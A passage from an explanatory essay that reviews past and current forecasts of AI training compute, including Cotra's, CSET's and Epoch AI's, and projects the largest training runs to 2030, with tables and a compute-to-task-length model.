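Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but cost didn't end it. Growth slowed around 2018, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and even GPT-4 cost only 1/500 of the company limit. Carey had presented his limits as upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner.

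He also predicted that within 3.5 years, training compute would pass the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. His median estimate for that amount works out to about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra was the first model known to exceed it, eight years after his prediction.

### Cotra's path for spending

To estimate when AI would transform the economy, Cotra compared the compute developers could afford with estimates of the compute needed, based on brains and evolution. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. Together, these assumptions imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, growing about 1.9× a year after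 that.

Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was close to Cotra's forecast because two errors in it nearly cancelled out. The run cost about $425 million in 2020 dollars, less than half of what she expected, but each dollar bought about three times as much compute as she expected. Rental prices are typically about twice as high as such cost estimates, and at those prices both of her assumptions would have been closer.

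Her path reaches 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, not far above GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶. The match is less impressive if companies have trained larger models without disclosing their size.

Her forecast of AI ability did much worse. She expected AI to match humans in about the 2050s, which now looks late to most forecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates were about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put newer data into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

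### The 2022 warning

In CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to show that it was unsustainable. If the price of compute stayed the same, training one model would cost more than annual US output by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen only 11 months later, in May 2027.

Chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and lasted three years. By December 2025, training a single model would need every AI chip in data centres for three years. At the speed they assumed for each chip, that would be about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 3,000 times as much as the largest known training run at that date.

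CSET thought that a slowdown "may have already begun", and later data supported this. It also reasonably estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $200 million. By comparison, GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $40 million.

CSET's policy conclusion, that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, has held up less well. Algorithms did improve quickly, but the compute used in the largest training run also grew about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. CSET had ruled out growth of more than 10× a year, which still allowed for growth of 4× a year.

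### Why the projections missed

The 2018 trend covered a period of unusually fast growth, when researchers were moving from a few graphics cards to hundreds of chips, a move they could make only once. Carey and CSET both doubted that the trend would continue, but they used the same rate to work out when it would end, so their dates are of little use for judging slower growth.

Several projections also treated a limit as fixed. CSET reported experts' doubts that developers could spread language models over many more chips than GPT-3 had used, but developers later used 100,000 at once. The 2009 storage forecast was similarly wrong about the technical limits of flash memory.

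Budgets changed the most, because companies spent more when models proved useful. In 2022, CSET called $2 billion a very high price for a model, though one a nation-state could afford. Anthropic now spends about five times that on compute every quarter. Carey's limit for the US government was $200 billion, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than that on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. These sums pay for much more than one training run, but they show that past budgets were a poor guide to later spending. Poor results can also reduce spending, so a projection that assumes steady growth in budgets has the same weakness.

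### From the latest record to 2030

The table projects growth from the two latest record models at three constant rates. The 5× rate is Epoch AI's fitted trend since 2020, and 4× is the low end of its interval. The 2.5× rate is the growth in sales of AI computing power. The largest training run would grow at this rate if it used a constant share of new chips. The last column gives the rate needed to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030.

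| Starting model | End date | 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | January 2030 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 7.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.8× |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | December 2030 | 7.2 × 10²⁸ | 9.1 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³⁰ | 3.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January 2030 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 9.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | December 2030 | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.4 × 10²⁹ | 8.8 × 10²⁹ | 3.5× |

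"By 2030" can mean the start or the end of the year, and the 11 months between them raise the projection by a factor of 2.3 to 4.4. The choice of starting model matters about as much. GPT-6 Astra came 14 months after Grok 4 but used less than twice as much compute, so starting from it raises the growth rate needed to reach the target by January 2030 from 3.8× to 5.0× a year.

Both starting points have problems. Transformer reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models, so other developers had little reason to copy its scale. GPT-6 Astra may not hold the record, since *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10²⁷ FLOP as a plausible figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If someone had completed a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, the required growth rate would be 4.2× a year for January 2030 and 3.1× a year for December 2030.

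The date when the largest training run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP depends more on the growth rate than on the starting estimate. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, that date is January 2030 at 5× a year, July 2030 at 4×, July 2032 at 2.5×, and 2035 at 1.9×, the pace of the known record since Grok 3. A threefold error in GPT-6 Astra's compute would move the date by less than ten months at 4× a year.

### Letting the growth rate fall

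Growth could slow before 2030 if training runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI estimates will happen in about 2027, and if the leading developers run out of chips to take over from other users. The next table applies both changes to GPT-6 Astra, using the start of 2029 as an assumed date for the second.

| Period | Growth per year | Largest run at the end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | 5× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
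| May 2027 to January 2029 | 3.6× | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| January 2029 to December 2030 | 2.5× | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

Growth on this path averages 3.2× a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in May 2031. OpenAI's plans are consistent with the middle row. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power supply would grow 2.5× a year. With chips getting about 1.4× as efficient each year, its computing power would grow 3.5× a year.

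About 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore a reasonable central projection for the end of 2030. Growth at the record's recent rate of 1.9× a year would give 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and growth at 5× a year would give 8.8 × 10²⁹. The 5× rate assumes that the known record has badly understated recent growth or that growth is about to speed up.

### What slower compute growth would do to ability

The model by Whitfill and colleagues links compute to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. It starts from two steady trends. According to the research group METR, the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, for training and experiments combined, also grew at a roughly constant rate.

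In their model, task length depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If both trends are steady, the relationship must be a power law:

task length ∝ (*A* × *C*)^γ

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes tasks about 2.8 times as long. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

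A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find. In the long run, *A* then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the result is

growth rate of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year halves the rate, and task length would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

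Under OpenAI's spending projections, the delay to month-long tasks is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. For example, task length must double about twice to go from a week to a month, which takes 14 months at the old pace and 28 months at half that pace.

They tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. Allowing for this lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

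The model's most debatable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a fixed supply of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems working as researchers could make a much larger difference if their number and skill grew quickly.

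The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that task length began growing faster in about 2024, when reasoning models appeared, with no matching jump in training compute. If new methods can speed up progress like this, a compute slowdown would cause shorter delays than the model predicts. The data are consistent with that possibility, because the same framework puts algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

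### Other forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest models of 2030 would need about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Reaching that level from GPT-6 Astra by December 2030 would require compute to grow 4.4× a year. Epoch AI also expected more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but the number of such models is already well behind that pace.

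In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) projects training compute from electricity supply instead of extending a trend line. He estimates the power each leading company will have, assigns part of it to a three-month pre-training run, and multiplies by the expected speed of the chips.

| Year of model | Power for the run | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
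| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

The growth is uneven because power and chip generations change at different times, but it averages 2.8× a year. Many of the inputs are guesses, but the assumed share of computing power is plausible because using a third of a company's chips for three months takes about 8% of a year's compute, close to the 7% of compute spending that OpenAI devoted to final training runs in 2024.

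Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* calculates that the US government could fund a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about two years ahead of trend if it spent $244 billion a year for three years, matching NASA's share of American output at the peak of the Apollo programme. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together already plan to spend about three times that annual sum in 2026, but that money will be spread across many data centres and uses.

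Analysts' forecasts of capex in 2030 are only about a quarter of what the recent trend implies. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050. If spending on the largest training run stayed at GPT-6 Astra's level, better price-performance alone would raise the compute of such a run to only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2030.
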